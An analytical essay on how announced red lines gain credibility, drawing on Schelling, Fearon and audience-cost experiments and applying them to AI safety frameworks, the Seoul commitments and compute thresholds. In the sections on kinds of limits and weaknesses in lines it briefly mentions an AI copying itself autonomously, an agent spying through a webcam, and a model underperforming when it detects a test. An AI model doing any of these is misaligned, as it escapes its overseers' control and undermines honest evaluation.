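# Credible public thresholds and their enforcement in arms control and AI governance

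## What a public threshold is and who has to believe it

A public threshold is a limit that a government or company announces in advance, stating or hinting at what it will do if someone crosses it. Governments have long set thresholds for nuclear programmes, troop movements and chemical weapons. Since late 2023, AI developers have published thresholds for systems that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and legislators have written others into law. The party that announces the limit is the declarer, and the party whose conduct it restricts is the target. A red line is a threshold backed by a threat against whoever crosses it.

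Announcing a limit takes little effort, and the actors it is meant to restrain know this. A threshold can achieve only as much as its credibility allows, where credibility is how likely observers think the declarer is to carry out the stated response. There are usually several observers, such as a rival, an ally, a regulator or a customer, and they do not all look for the same evidence.

### The phrase "red line"

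The phrase "red line" came into diplomacy largely through Israel, where its Hebrew equivalent, *kav adom*, also refers to the critical water level of the Sea of Galilee. In Visual Thesaurus' *Of Pinpricks and Slam-Dunks*, the lexicographer Ben Zimmer found Israeli politicians choosing it over "line in the sand" from at least 1975, when Foreign Minister Yigal Allon used it to describe America's refusal to sacrifice Israel in return for Arab support.

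A year later, when Syria was intervening in the Lebanese civil war, Israel had to explain its own line. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the line had several components. JTA's report of the session, *Rabin Details Israeli Policies, Hits Soviets, Praises U.S*, listed them as the aims and targets of the foreign forces in Lebanon, their position and distance from Israel, their strength, and how long they stayed in one area. This list was too vague to tell Syrian commanders which moves were safe. In this early case, Israel gave the precise threshold only in private, by sending Syria a line on a map through Washington. *The United States, Israel and the 1976 Red Lines in Lebanon* (2021), a study of American and Israeli archives, concludes that this was the line Syria could not cross without provoking a violent response. Israel bent on several of its other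 conditions, but Syria understood that it must not cross the line on the map.

Others adopted the phrase "red line". *Red Line* (Wilton, 2003), a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes a 1994 Reuters story on North Korea. In that story, the red line was the unmonitored removal of reactor fuel, and the response was a push for UN sanctions. *The ever-changing lexicon* (The World Today, 2015) dates the phrase's everyday use to 2012, when Barack Obama applied it to Syria's chemical weapons.

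### The five parts

A complete threshold has a limit, a way to detect a crossing, a response, someone who decides whether a crossing has happened, and an assurance that the declarer will not punish a target who complies. Declarers most often neglect the assurance, but a target who expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with a promise not to shoot someone who stops.

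Israel's warning about Iran's nuclear programme was strongest on the limit and on how to detect a crossing. Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, asked the world to draw a red line on uranium enrichment, the process that concentrates the isotope a bomb needs. He placed the line before the end of medium enrichment, the second of three stages, which he expected Iran to finish by the following summer at the latest. He relied on public reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to detect a crossing. He chose enrichment because he thought it easier to detect than work on a detonator. Enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges in very large plants, he argued, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom. Intelligence services, he said, had already missed even an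 enrichment plant, built under a mountain, for more than two years.

The other parts were weak or missing. Netanyahu never said what the response would be, though he called the plants visible and vulnerable and said that outsiders could "credibly target" them. He did not say who would judge whether Iran had reached the limit, or how much uranium would count as reaching it. Washington also had a different line. Hymans and Gratias contrast Obama's position, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's, no Iranian capability to make one. Iran could gain that capability and still be well short of having a weapon. As for assurance, Iran would gain little by complying, since compliance would allow more time for sanctions and diplomacy meant to make it dismantle the whole weapons programme.

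An AI developer's limit on a dangerous capability has the same parts. Developers set these limits in frontier safety frameworks, policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards or halts that each one triggers ("frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems). The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the large developers' industry body, describes two thresholds in sequence. The first limit might be the ability to help an unskilled person make a known chemical weapon, with the developer's own tests as the means of detection. If the model has that ability, the developer adds safeguards and then applies the second threshold, which is whether the safeguards make the model safe enough to release or to train further. If they don't, the response is a pause or a restriction. The developer decides at both steps.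 The assurance is automatic, because a model that passes goes on sale.

The limit itself can also drift. The Forum reports that some developers measure risk against a fixed historical standard, while others measure how much their model adds to existing risk. A fixed standard can put a careful firm at a disadvantage when its rivals are less careful. When developers measure only added risk, each release raises the baseline for the next, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

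### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. Most of the others followed from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, accepted these voluntary terms at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen leading developers that had published one after signing.

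The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to monitor how close a system comes to a breach. They also promised to set out in advance what they would do after a breach. Under the strongest clause, a company will not develop or deploy a system if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

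Of the five parts, the commitments define the response firmly but leave the decision largely to the company. A company may proceed only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below a line it drew itself. Home governments have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate". Companies may revise their approach as the science changes, provided they publish their reasons, and they may withhold details if publishing them would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Nobody outside the company can impose a penalty. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

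### Who has to believe it

Between states, the first audience for a threshold is the rival government, but it is seldom the only one. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that American officials had worded most of their statements on Iran to deter Iran and reassure allies without provoking an escalation too early. Those aims conflict, because a blunt statement that reassures an ally may convince the rival that an attack is coming whatever it does. The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, have not yet set a threshold. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, which War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes as confidence-building measures, with no means of verification or enforcement.

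A state that sets a limit for companies has to convince their managers that it would notice a violation and act on it. It also has to convince each company that it would act against the others, since a firm that expects the state to be lax with its competitors will expect to lose ground by complying. Violations are hard to notice in the United States. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. They put the annual budget of the main federal testing body at 15 million dollars, compared with nearly 90 million for its British counterpart.

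When a company limits its own conduct, it is both declarer and target, so a threat makes little sense because the firm would be threatening to punish itself. The people who have to believe its promise are all outside the decision. Governments are judging whether to leave the matter to the industry, rivals are judging whether they can safely hold back too, and employees and investors also have a stake. A promise with no visible penalty for breaking it gives them little reason to believe it. The most recent example is a text that the French presidency announced on 9 November 2026, whose signatories included seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions.

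The remaining relation is between a developer and a customer who buys access to its model under rules that forbid certain uses, such as mass surveillance. The customer has to believe that the developer would detect a violation and cut off access, even if that meant losing the contract. A small customer has good reason to believe this. A very large one, or a government that also regulates the developer, may suspect that the developer needs the relationship too much to enforce the rule.

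### Four kinds of AI limit

Limits on AI differ in what they restrict, and therefore in what would count as evidence of a crossing. A capability threshold concerns what a system can do. A compute threshold concerns the amount of arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum piece by members of its council on the future of AI, distinguishes two other kinds, which are limits on how people may use a system and limits on how the system may behave, whoever asks.

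| Kind of limit | Example | Evidence of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model able to help an unskilled person make a chemical weapon must have extra safeguards | Tests before release |
| Compute | Under the EU's AI Act, training with more than 10^25 FLOP brings a presumption of systemic risk and extra duties | The developer's training records |
| Forbidden use | The EU's ban on public social scoring | Logs, contracts and witnesses, after the event |
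| Forbidden behaviour | An AI system must not copy itself autonomously | Tests and design review beforehand, monitoring afterwards |

The same harm can fall under more than one heading. If improper surveillance is banned as a use, the ban binds the police force or firm that runs the cameras. If it is banned as a behaviour, the ban binds an AI agent that might look through someone's webcam to help with an otherwise legitimate task.

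A forbidden use is an event, so an investigator can look for traces of it, and one well-documented case is enough proof. A model can have a capability that nobody ever uses, so the proof has to come from tests, ideally before any harm occurs. One success in those tests shows that the model has the capability, but a hundred failures may show only that the testers prompted it badly. Even a success can be disputed because, as the World Economic Forum piece notes of weapons advice, what counts as effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The customer holds most of the evidence of a forbidden use, while the developer holds most of the evidence of a capability. Compute is the easiest of the four to count but the least informative, since it measures the size of the effort and is only a rough indication of how dangerous the result is.

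Behaviour limits raise the standard of proof further. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that once regulators have defined a forbidden behaviour precisely enough to test, developers should have to show in advance that their systems will not engage in it, much as nuclear plant operators must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before starting up. The post concedes that developers of today's language models probably could not do so, but holds that the required level of safety should depend on what people need for their protection, not on what developers can currently achieve. That position is coherent, but it makes the limit less credible. A limit that every existing product would fail amounts to a ban on the present technology, and companies will doubt that any government means to enforce one.

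### Credibility, compulsion and enforcement

Credibility applies to a particular threat at a particular time. Reputation is a longer-lasting belief about a declarer, based on its past conduct, and it affects how others read all its threats and promises. A declarer can have one without the other. A government with a poor record may still convince a neighbour that it would fight for its own capital. A developer may have kept all its past commitments and still convince nobody that it would stop training when a rival is one month behind.

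How believable a threat must be also depends on whether it is meant to prevent an action or reverse one. A target of deterrence only has to refrain, and it can do so quietly, even while denying that it ever intended to act. Schelling used the term compellence for threats meant to make a target give up something it is already doing, which it must do in full view and usually by a deadline. Netanyahu's speech contained both kinds of threat. The red line was meant to keep Iran from finishing medium enrichment, and the sanctions were meant to make it dismantle what it had built. For AI, an order to withdraw a model that millions of people already use is harder to obey than a ban on releasing one, so it needs a more believable threat.

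Verification establishes whether someone has crossed a limit, but responding to a violation may be somebody else's job. The IAEA's inspectors report on a country's nuclear material, while the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto, decides on any sanctions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claim that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, a developer could no longer hide that it had crossed a limit, but some authority would still have to be willing to stop it.

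## How a threat to enforce can be made believable, and how lines are evaded

Anyone who sets a limit will find it hard to prove in advance that they are willing to enforce it, because someone who was bluffing would make the same announcement. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling began by noting that nobody doubts the United States would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would defend France. No government can settle a doubt like that by repeating its promise.

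Schelling's answer was to give up the option of backing down. An enemy may keep advancing in the hope that an army with a bridge behind it will retreat, but if the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to expect it to fight. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland, where they would have been very hard to evacuate under fire. The move committed him to defending the island and, Schelling thought, probably committed the United States to helping him.

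The American garrison in West Berlin worked in much the same way. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but, as Schelling put it, they could die, and the United States would then have had to respond. Their presence left Moscow with what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision.

A declarer can also stake its reputation on enforcement. In 1955, Congress passed a resolution on defending Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling thought the ceremony of passing it deepened the obligation, because the United States could no longer back down without a great loss of prestige. It could not do this for every small territory, because each further promise would have made the others less credible.

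A government can also make a threat believable by handing the decision to people who are less likely to hesitate. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling mentions it alongside Roger Fisher's suggestion that states write disarmament obligations into their domestic law so that each government would enforce them against itself.

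### Four ways to pay for a signal

A declarer can commit itself to enforcing a line by removing its own option to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Other sacrifices only signal how much the declarer cares. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before James Fearon separated them.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a threat believable, called tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties her hands is penalised only if she backs down. The usual example is a public threat that voters will punish her for not carrying out, a penalty known as an audience cost. A leader who sinks costs spends money at once, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it. In the pure case, the spending does not make fighting any more attractive,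 but it is persuasive because a leader who cared little about the dispute would not have spent so much.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because a leader who has made it harder to back down may have to fight. Researchers still dispute how heavily real voters punish an empty threat. Most real signals also combine the two types. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time, because a government pays for mobilisation whatever happens, and having troops in place improves its chance of winning and so gives it less reason to back down.

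In Fearon's two mechanisms, a sunk cost comes early and the declarer cannot avoid it, while a tied-hands cost comes late and the declarer can avoid it by keeping its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this leaves the other two combinations of timing and avoidability unnamed.

He called one combination instalment costs, which fall due later whatever happens. His example is the upkeep of an American nuclear base in a NATO country, which he puts at about 260 million dollars a year. A declarer that could stop paying must also convince observers that it will keep up the instalments. He called the other combination reducible costs, which the declarer pays early but can recover, at least in part, by carrying out the threat. A government that builds bomb shelters has already paid part of the cost of a war, so fighting becomes cheaper for it even if its chance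 of winning stays the same. Kennedy did this on a small scale in October 1962 when he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo.

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, under one of the four arrangements and at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 raised the ratings under every arrangement, but a cost of 2 raised them significantly only when X would recover the cost by acting.

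That result is odd, because X ended up with the same balance in the reducible and tied-hands versions, losing nothing if it acted and the full amount if it did not. Participants seem to have given extra weight to money that X had already paid. They were members of the public judging invented countries, and a foreign ministry or a company's board might not make the same distinction.

All four costs have counterparts in AI:

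| Cost | When the declarer pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it backs down | A developer signs contracts that penalise it for releasing a model that failed its own safety tests |
| Sunk | At once, with no refund | A developer holds back a finished model for months of outside testing |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | A government funds a permanent staff of model testers |
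| Reducible | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by acting | A developer keeps its previous model ready to run, so that withdrawing the new one would cost less |

By this measure, Britain's much larger budget for model testing sends a stronger signal than America's. But the budget shows only that the British government wants to know about dangerous models, and it might still hesitate to act against a company that had built one.

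### When a declarer will act

A simple inequality brings these costs together. Let V be the value to the declarer of stopping a violation, A the cost of backing down after announcing a response, and E the cost of acting. The declarer acts if

V + A > E

Suppose that V is 6 and E is 10. A declarer that had announced nothing would tolerate the violation, because it would lose more than it gained by stopping it. If the declarer has announced a response and would lose 5 by backing down, the left side is 11, which is greater than E, so it acts. These numbers, like the others in this section, are illustrative.

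Observers rarely know E. If they think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, they will estimate a 10% chance that the silent declarer acts and a 60% chance that the one with tied hands does. Tying hands raises A, and reducible costs lower E. Pure sunk costs and instalment costs change none of the three terms, and can persuade observers only that V was already high.

A target can evade a line even when the declarer sincerely intends to enforce it. Suppose the target splits the same violation into five equal steps. Stopping any one step is now worth 1.2 to the declarer, and ignoring it brings a further loss of 1 in embarrassment. The declarer therefore loses 2.2 by ignoring a step, far less than the 10 it would lose by enforcing the line, so it lets each step pass in turn. By the end it has lost 11, more than it would have lost by preventing the whole violation at the start.

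One way to evade a line is incremental advance, or salami tactics, which Schelling said a child must have invented. Athenarium's summary of his book quotes his example of a child who is told not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank and tests how much he can get away with. In AI, the steps might be a series of model updates, each slightly more capable than the last and none alarming enough to justify taking a popular product off the market. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar "risk creep", which can happen without anyone planning it.

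A declarer that looks ahead can do a little better. At the first step, it could weigh the full 11 it stands to lose against the 10 it would lose by responding, and decide to respond. By the second step, a response could save only 8.8, so it would no longer be worthwhile. The declarer would therefore have to give its full response to the first and mildest step, when onlookers would find that response absurdly harsh. It would also need to be about 89% sure that the other four steps were coming, which the target will deny.

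A response that does less harm to the declarer helps more. If the declarer can stop a single step at a loss of 2 to itself, it will find every step worth punishing. It can also define the limit so that steps are added together. For example, a regulator could compare each new model with the one the company was selling two years earlier, or count several linked training runs as one.

### How far one lapse should lower belief

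Schelling thought threats depend on one another. He wrote that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe it would react in another. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how strong that effect should be.

Suppose observers think that a declarer is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted. Committed declarers enforce their limits 90% of the time and others 40%, so observers expect enforcement with a probability of 0.65. The declarer then lets a crossing pass. A committed declarer would do this 10% of the time and an uncommitted one 60%, so the probability that this declarer is committed falls from one half to

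(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/7

The probability that the declarer will enforce its limit next time is (1/7 × 0.9) + (6/7 × 0.4), or 0.47. Even if it enforced the limit on the next two occasions, that probability would recover only to 0.63.

If committed declarers enforce 60% of the time and others 40%, the same lapse hardly matters, because observers already knew that even committed declarers let many crossings pass. The lapse lowers the probability that the declarer is committed from 0.5 to 0.4, and expected enforcement from 0.50 to 0.48.

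Disputes about whether a lapse ruins credibility are therefore partly about how much observers think declarers differ, and partly about whether they see a later crossing as similar to the one that was ignored. A government that ignores a crossing where V is small reveals little about what it would do where V is large. A lapse that nobody notices changes no beliefs, so a declarer reluctant to act has a reason not to look very hard for crossings.

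### Four weaknesses in a line

A target that can find a way round the line may never have to test the declarer's resolve. This possibility is central to the political scientist Dan Altman's work. ISSF's review of his article "Advancing Without Attacking" contrasts his account of crises with the established view that states prevail by signalling resolve. Altman and Nicholas Miller, writing about nuclear programmes, identified four weaknesses a target can exploit: a line may be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

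Nothing distinguishes an arbitrary line from the points on either side of it. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling compared a war without nuclear weapons to one with a few. "None" is a natural stopping place, but a government that has used ten such weapons has no obvious reason not to use an eleventh. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP has the same weakness, because a model trained with slightly more is not noticeably more dangerous than one trained with slightly less. A regulator would therefore struggle to justify a severe penalty for narrowly crossing it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that red lines for capabilities are similarly hard to place. AI improves through many small gains, and a model can do extremely well on tests while still being far from an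 existential danger, so it is hard to say where between the two the line should go.

If a line is imprecise, the parties can disagree about where it lies. Many AI limits depend on whether a model gives an unskilled person meaningful help with a weapon. A developer can admit that its model helps but argue that the help is not meaningful, or that the people in the trial were more skilled than the limit assumed.

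States and developers can evade a line that covers only one route to a capability by taking another route. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) reviews the case for drawing the nuclear line at a test explosion, which is unmistakable even from a distance and which states have regularly used to announce their weapons. But Israel built a stockpile without testing, and India called its 1974 test peaceful and met a fairly mild reaction. Lebovic doubts that Iran could have followed either example. In AI, a limit on training compute does not cover what developers do with a model after training it. They can make it more capable by letting it use more computation on each answer, or they can train a smaller model on its outputs.

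A line is unverifiable if others cannot establish that someone has crossed it. If a developer uses its strongest model only inside the company, outsiders cannot test it. Even with full access, evaluators may be unable to distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that performs badly when it detects a test.

Fixing one of these weaknesses often makes another worse. Compute can be measured precisely and fairly easily, but a limit on it is arbitrary and incomplete. A limit on dangerous capability is closer to what people fear but much harder to define. Lebovic finds the same temptation to focus on what is easy to count in the Cold War, when American officials argued at length over numbers of missiles and warheads although their real disagreement was about Soviet intentions. Their alarm subsided once the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections, even though the structure of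 its nuclear force had not changed much.

### Ambiguity about the limit and about the response

Those who declare a limit can be vague about where it lies or about what they will do when someone crosses it, and these two kinds of vagueness have quite different effects. Schelling used Berlin to illustrate the distinction. The western sectors had clear boundaries and Western troops inside them, so everyone knew what would count as an attack, but nobody had specified the response. An attack would have started a process that could easily have got out of hand, and that uncertainty was part of the deterrent.

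The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up, Western governments could decide that their obligations did not require them to use force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected them to choose this lenient interpretation. A vague limit lets whoever declared it avoid enforcing it, and the target can see that too.

A vague threat is harder to exploit because the target cannot work out whether a crossing would be worth the punishment. It also lets the declarer fit its reaction to the offence, which is what the five small steps call for. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's government often made clear demands without specifying the consequences. But a declarer that never said what it would do can pass off a feeble protest as the promised response, so A is lower. Vagueness also helps only a declarer that has several responses available and would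 be willing to use at least one.

The Seoul commitments have the opposite design. The response is firm, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. By Schelling's reasoning this design is weaker, because a company facing an expensive response will look for a lenient reading of the limit.

A very clear limit can seem to permit everything just short of it. Iran went a long way towards a bomb without building one, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes it as a nuclear threshold state by the time of the 2023–25 regional conflict. This status may deter a state's enemies, who must fear that it could quickly build a weapon, but it may also invite a preventive attack. In June 2025, American and Israeli strikes destroyed some of Iran's major nuclear facilities, as the Washington Institute's *The Abiding Question of the Iranian Bomb* recounts.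 Other states in Iran's position may now put less trust in any implied assurance that stopping short of a weapon will keep them safe.

### The commitment trap

In a 2000 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that binding oneself to carry out a threat can create a "commitment trap". He was writing about American threats to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Such a threat may prevent some attacks, but if one happens anyway, a president may feel obliged to use nuclear weapons mainly to prove that the threat was genuine.

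In the worked example, a declarer that has announced nothing loses 6 when someone commits the violation, while one that has tied its hands with an announcement responds and loses 10. The announcement is therefore worth making only if it cuts the chance of a violation by more than 40%, for example from one in two to below three in ten.

Kennedy accepted this kind of risk on 22 October 1962, when he said the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. His own defence policy, however, stressed proportionate responses. Schelling thought a government would be more likely to carry out such a threat on impulse than after reflection, though he did not call Kennedy's statement a bluff or a mistake.

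With AI, a government may fall into the trap because of an accident. A developer may learn only after training that its model can do something the law forbids, whereas states do not test nuclear weapons by mistake. If the government has promised an automatic shutdown, it must either punish a company that reported the problem honestly or back down publicly. Punishment would discourage other companies from reporting. A government can avoid this by promising a severe response when a developer conceals that it has crossed the threshold and a milder one when it reports the crossing promptly.

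### When a developer draws its own line

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling listed self-discipline among the subjects of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, along with wars, strikes and blackmail. He later applied the tactics of international conflict to people struggling with self-control. Someone who resolves to stop smoking has to enforce the rule against himself, and can always grant himself an exception.

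An AI developer with its own safety limit is in a similar position. For the company, E is the revenue and lead over rivals it would lose by halting a model. V is the harm that halting would prevent, weighted by how much the company cares about it. A is the damage to its standing with customers, staff and investors if it continues despite crossing the limit. The company can reduce A by rewriting its policy before anyone can accuse it of a breach. It can also test less thoroughly, since it doesn't have to act if it never discovers that a model has crossed the limit.

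Outsiders then have to decide what a rewritten limit means. Governments that keep moving their red lines seriously damage their own credibility, according to The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran*. A developer has a better excuse than a government, because knowledge about the risks does change. If committed and uncommitted companies revise their limits equally often, outsiders can't tell which kind they are dealing with from the fact of a revision alone, but its timing may tell them a good deal. Suppose that uncommitted companies relax a limit shortly before a major release 50% of the time, and committed ones 10% of the time. If outsiders initially think a company is equally likely to be either kind, one such revision lowers the probability that it is committed from one half to one in six.

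Applying Schelling's methods would mean taking the release decision away from people who will be tempted to go ahead. A company could have an outside body run the tests and let someone with no share in the profits stop a release. A legislature could make published limits legally binding, much as Fisher proposed for disarmament. The company could deposit a large sum that it would get back only if it halts when its policy requires. If Quek's result held for companies, even a modest deposit would make the promise more believable. These arrangements make a badly drawn limit harder to correct, so they suit limits that the company is confident it will still want in a year.

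None of them does much about E, which depends heavily on what competitors do. Another commenter on *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argued that if competition is pushing Anthropic into conduct it would itself consider reckless, the company should not only disclose this but also say openly that it is being forced to take risks, and press for concrete regulation of safety testing. The inequality supports this argument. Suppose that for some developer V is 3 and A is 2. If E is 10 when it halts alone, it will carry on. If its rivals must halt at the same threshold, and E is therefore only 4, it will stop, although it cares no more about the danger than before.

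## What surveys and interviews show about broken threats

A public threat commits a leader only if someone punishes her for backing down. That punishment is A in the inequality V + A > E, and its size is hard to estimate from historical cases. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty tend not to make empty threats, so most of the empty threats on record probably come from leaders who expected little or no penalty. Political scientists have therefore turned to survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign whether a fictional president backs down.

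### The standard experiment

Respondents read about a crisis abroad. In one version the president stays out of it, and in another he threatens to use force and then does nothing. Because the versions are randomly assigned, the difference in the president's average approval measures the audience cost. Tomz (2007) reported the first direct evidence of such a cost in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, and found it under a wide range of conditions.

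Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out a puzzle in Tomz's results. He found that a president suffered more politically for backing down once fighting had begun, but suffered no more for backing down after a display of force than after a verbal threat alone. In Fearon's theory, leaders show how serious they are by making it politically harder to back down before any fighting starts. If they can't do that, they have no way to show different degrees of seriousness.

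Trager and Vavreck tested whether a president could raise the price with words alone. They put their first experiment to 10,400 Americans in late 2006. Every respondent read that a country had massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and later invaded, and that the United States did not fight. The versions differed in what the president had said beforehand, and between 744 and 818 people read each of these three:

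| What the president said before the invasion | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | 40% | 25% |
| The United States will not tolerate an invasion | 25% | 46% |
| The US military will protect the smaller country | 16% | 61% |

Breaking the vague threat lowered the president's approval by 15 points, and breaking the specific one lowered it by 24. Schelling saw advantages in leaving the response vague, but these figures give an idea of how much less credible that makes a threat.

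Trager and Vavreck also tried giving the president an excuse. Some respondents read that he had said force was not in American interests at the time and that he would use diplomacy to make the invader withdraw. This excuse did not reduce the audience cost. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) reports that other researchers have found that leaders can justify backing down. One possible reason for the difference is that Trager and Vavreck's president offered no new facts. He could have said the same thing before making the threat, whereas a leader who has learned something since then has a better justification for backing down.

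### Backing down compared with fighting

A threat is believable on political grounds alone only if backing down would hurt the leader more than carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck compared the two in a second experiment, with 2,500 respondents in October 2008. They added one version in which the invader withdraws after the threat and two in which the president goes to war. In both wars, more than 4,000 American soldiers die in a twelve-month campaign, which drives the invader out in one version and fails in the other.

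A president who threatened and backed down got 24% approval, compared with 40% for one who fought and lost and 55% for one who fought and won. A president who cared only about his approval would therefore fight a war he was certain to lose rather than back down from a specific threat, and a foreign government that knew this would have to believe the threat.

But the threat explains only part of the pressure to fight. A president who stayed out from the start got 35%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 40% for losing a war. Respondents apparently thought a failed war with thousands of dead was no worse than leaving the small country undefended. The threat widened the advantage of fighting over not fighting from about 5 points to 16. This comparison is rough because Trager and Vavreck did not test a war that began without a threat.

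The president's party made no difference to the audience cost, but it did affect how people judged a war. When the president fought and lost, 53% disapproved of a Republican and 34% of a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters think Republicans are more willing to use force, and so are more likely to suspect a Republican of having started a needless war. In a follow-up with 664 students, the president was always a Democrat but had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove, and the results were much the same. If they are right, a foreign government should find a specific threat somewhat more believable from a dove, who would lose less support at home if a war went badly.

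Among independent voters, 65% disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out, compared with 23% for a Republican who did the same. Only 47 independents in total read those two versions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

### What the respondents are punishing

People who disapprove of a president for threatening war and then backing down may object to the broken promise or to the original threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the two reactions. They call the penalty for threatening force at all a "belligerence cost" and conclude that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

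Only the penalty for inconsistency ties a leader's hands. A president loses the support of people who oppose threats as soon as he makes one, and going to war won't win it back. That loss is closer to what Fearon calls a sunk cost.

Trager and Vavreck's respondents did not seem to object to threats themselves, since they most approved of the president whose threat made the rival withdraw. But this result is an average, and Kertzer and Brutger found that the pattern varies considerably with the leader's constituency. Liberals, for example, care less about inconsistency than conservatives do, so a president who depends on liberal voters may find it harder to commit himself by making a public threat.

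Nomikos doubts that reputation explains much of the public's disapproval of leaders who break threats. In experiments with Nicholas Sambanis, he found that people mostly judge leaders on competence, which he defines as the ability to achieve the outcome the public prefers or expects. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

He thinks the standard experiment mixes the two up. Respondents learn that the president stayed out or backed down but not why, so they supply their own reasons, such as that he discovered something about the enemy or never had a plan. Nomikos and Sambanis instead told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers were confident, respondents thought less of a president who stayed out, and the difference between their ratings of staying out and backing down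 shrank. The measured audience cost therefore depends partly on how attractive staying out looks.

In a placebo test, some respondents read about a foreign leader instead. If Americans punish a president for backing down because it damages their country's reputation, they should not care whether a foreign leader keeps his word. But respondents also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, almost entirely because respondents also had a lower opinion of those who stayed out. Nomikos infers that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general.

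That is a problem for the idea that voters are defending the national honour, but less of a problem for the idea that public threats tie a leader's hands. A president who will lose support if he backs down has a reason to carry out his threat, whatever his voters' motives.

The finding about competence is more serious, because it suggests that the penalty for backing down largely disappears when voters never wanted the leader to carry out the threat. Nomikos cites a poll in which only 12% of Americans supported a pre-emptive attack on Iran. He argues that Donald Trump could threaten Iran and back down with little political penalty, and that Iran's leaders had no reason to think otherwise. However, he allows that a president can build support for a war by changing how people see the conflict.

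Trager and Vavreck's experiment on wording fits this account poorly. Both presidents who made threats failed in the same way, yet the one who made the more specific threat lost nine points more. Nomikos could reply that a specific threat raises expectations, and that a leader who disappoints them looks less competent. That may be true, but it makes incompetence hard to distinguish from breaking one's word.

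### From approval ratings to political costs

Trager and Vavreck's second experiment is better evidence that backing down is unpopular than that losing a war is politically safe. In the experiment, 40% of respondents approved of a fictional president who had lost thousands of soldiers and achieved nothing. But respondents faced no consequences for approving of an imaginary war. When the experiment was run, support for George W. Bush's real wars had declined and his approval ratings were at their lowest, though the wars may not have been the only reason.

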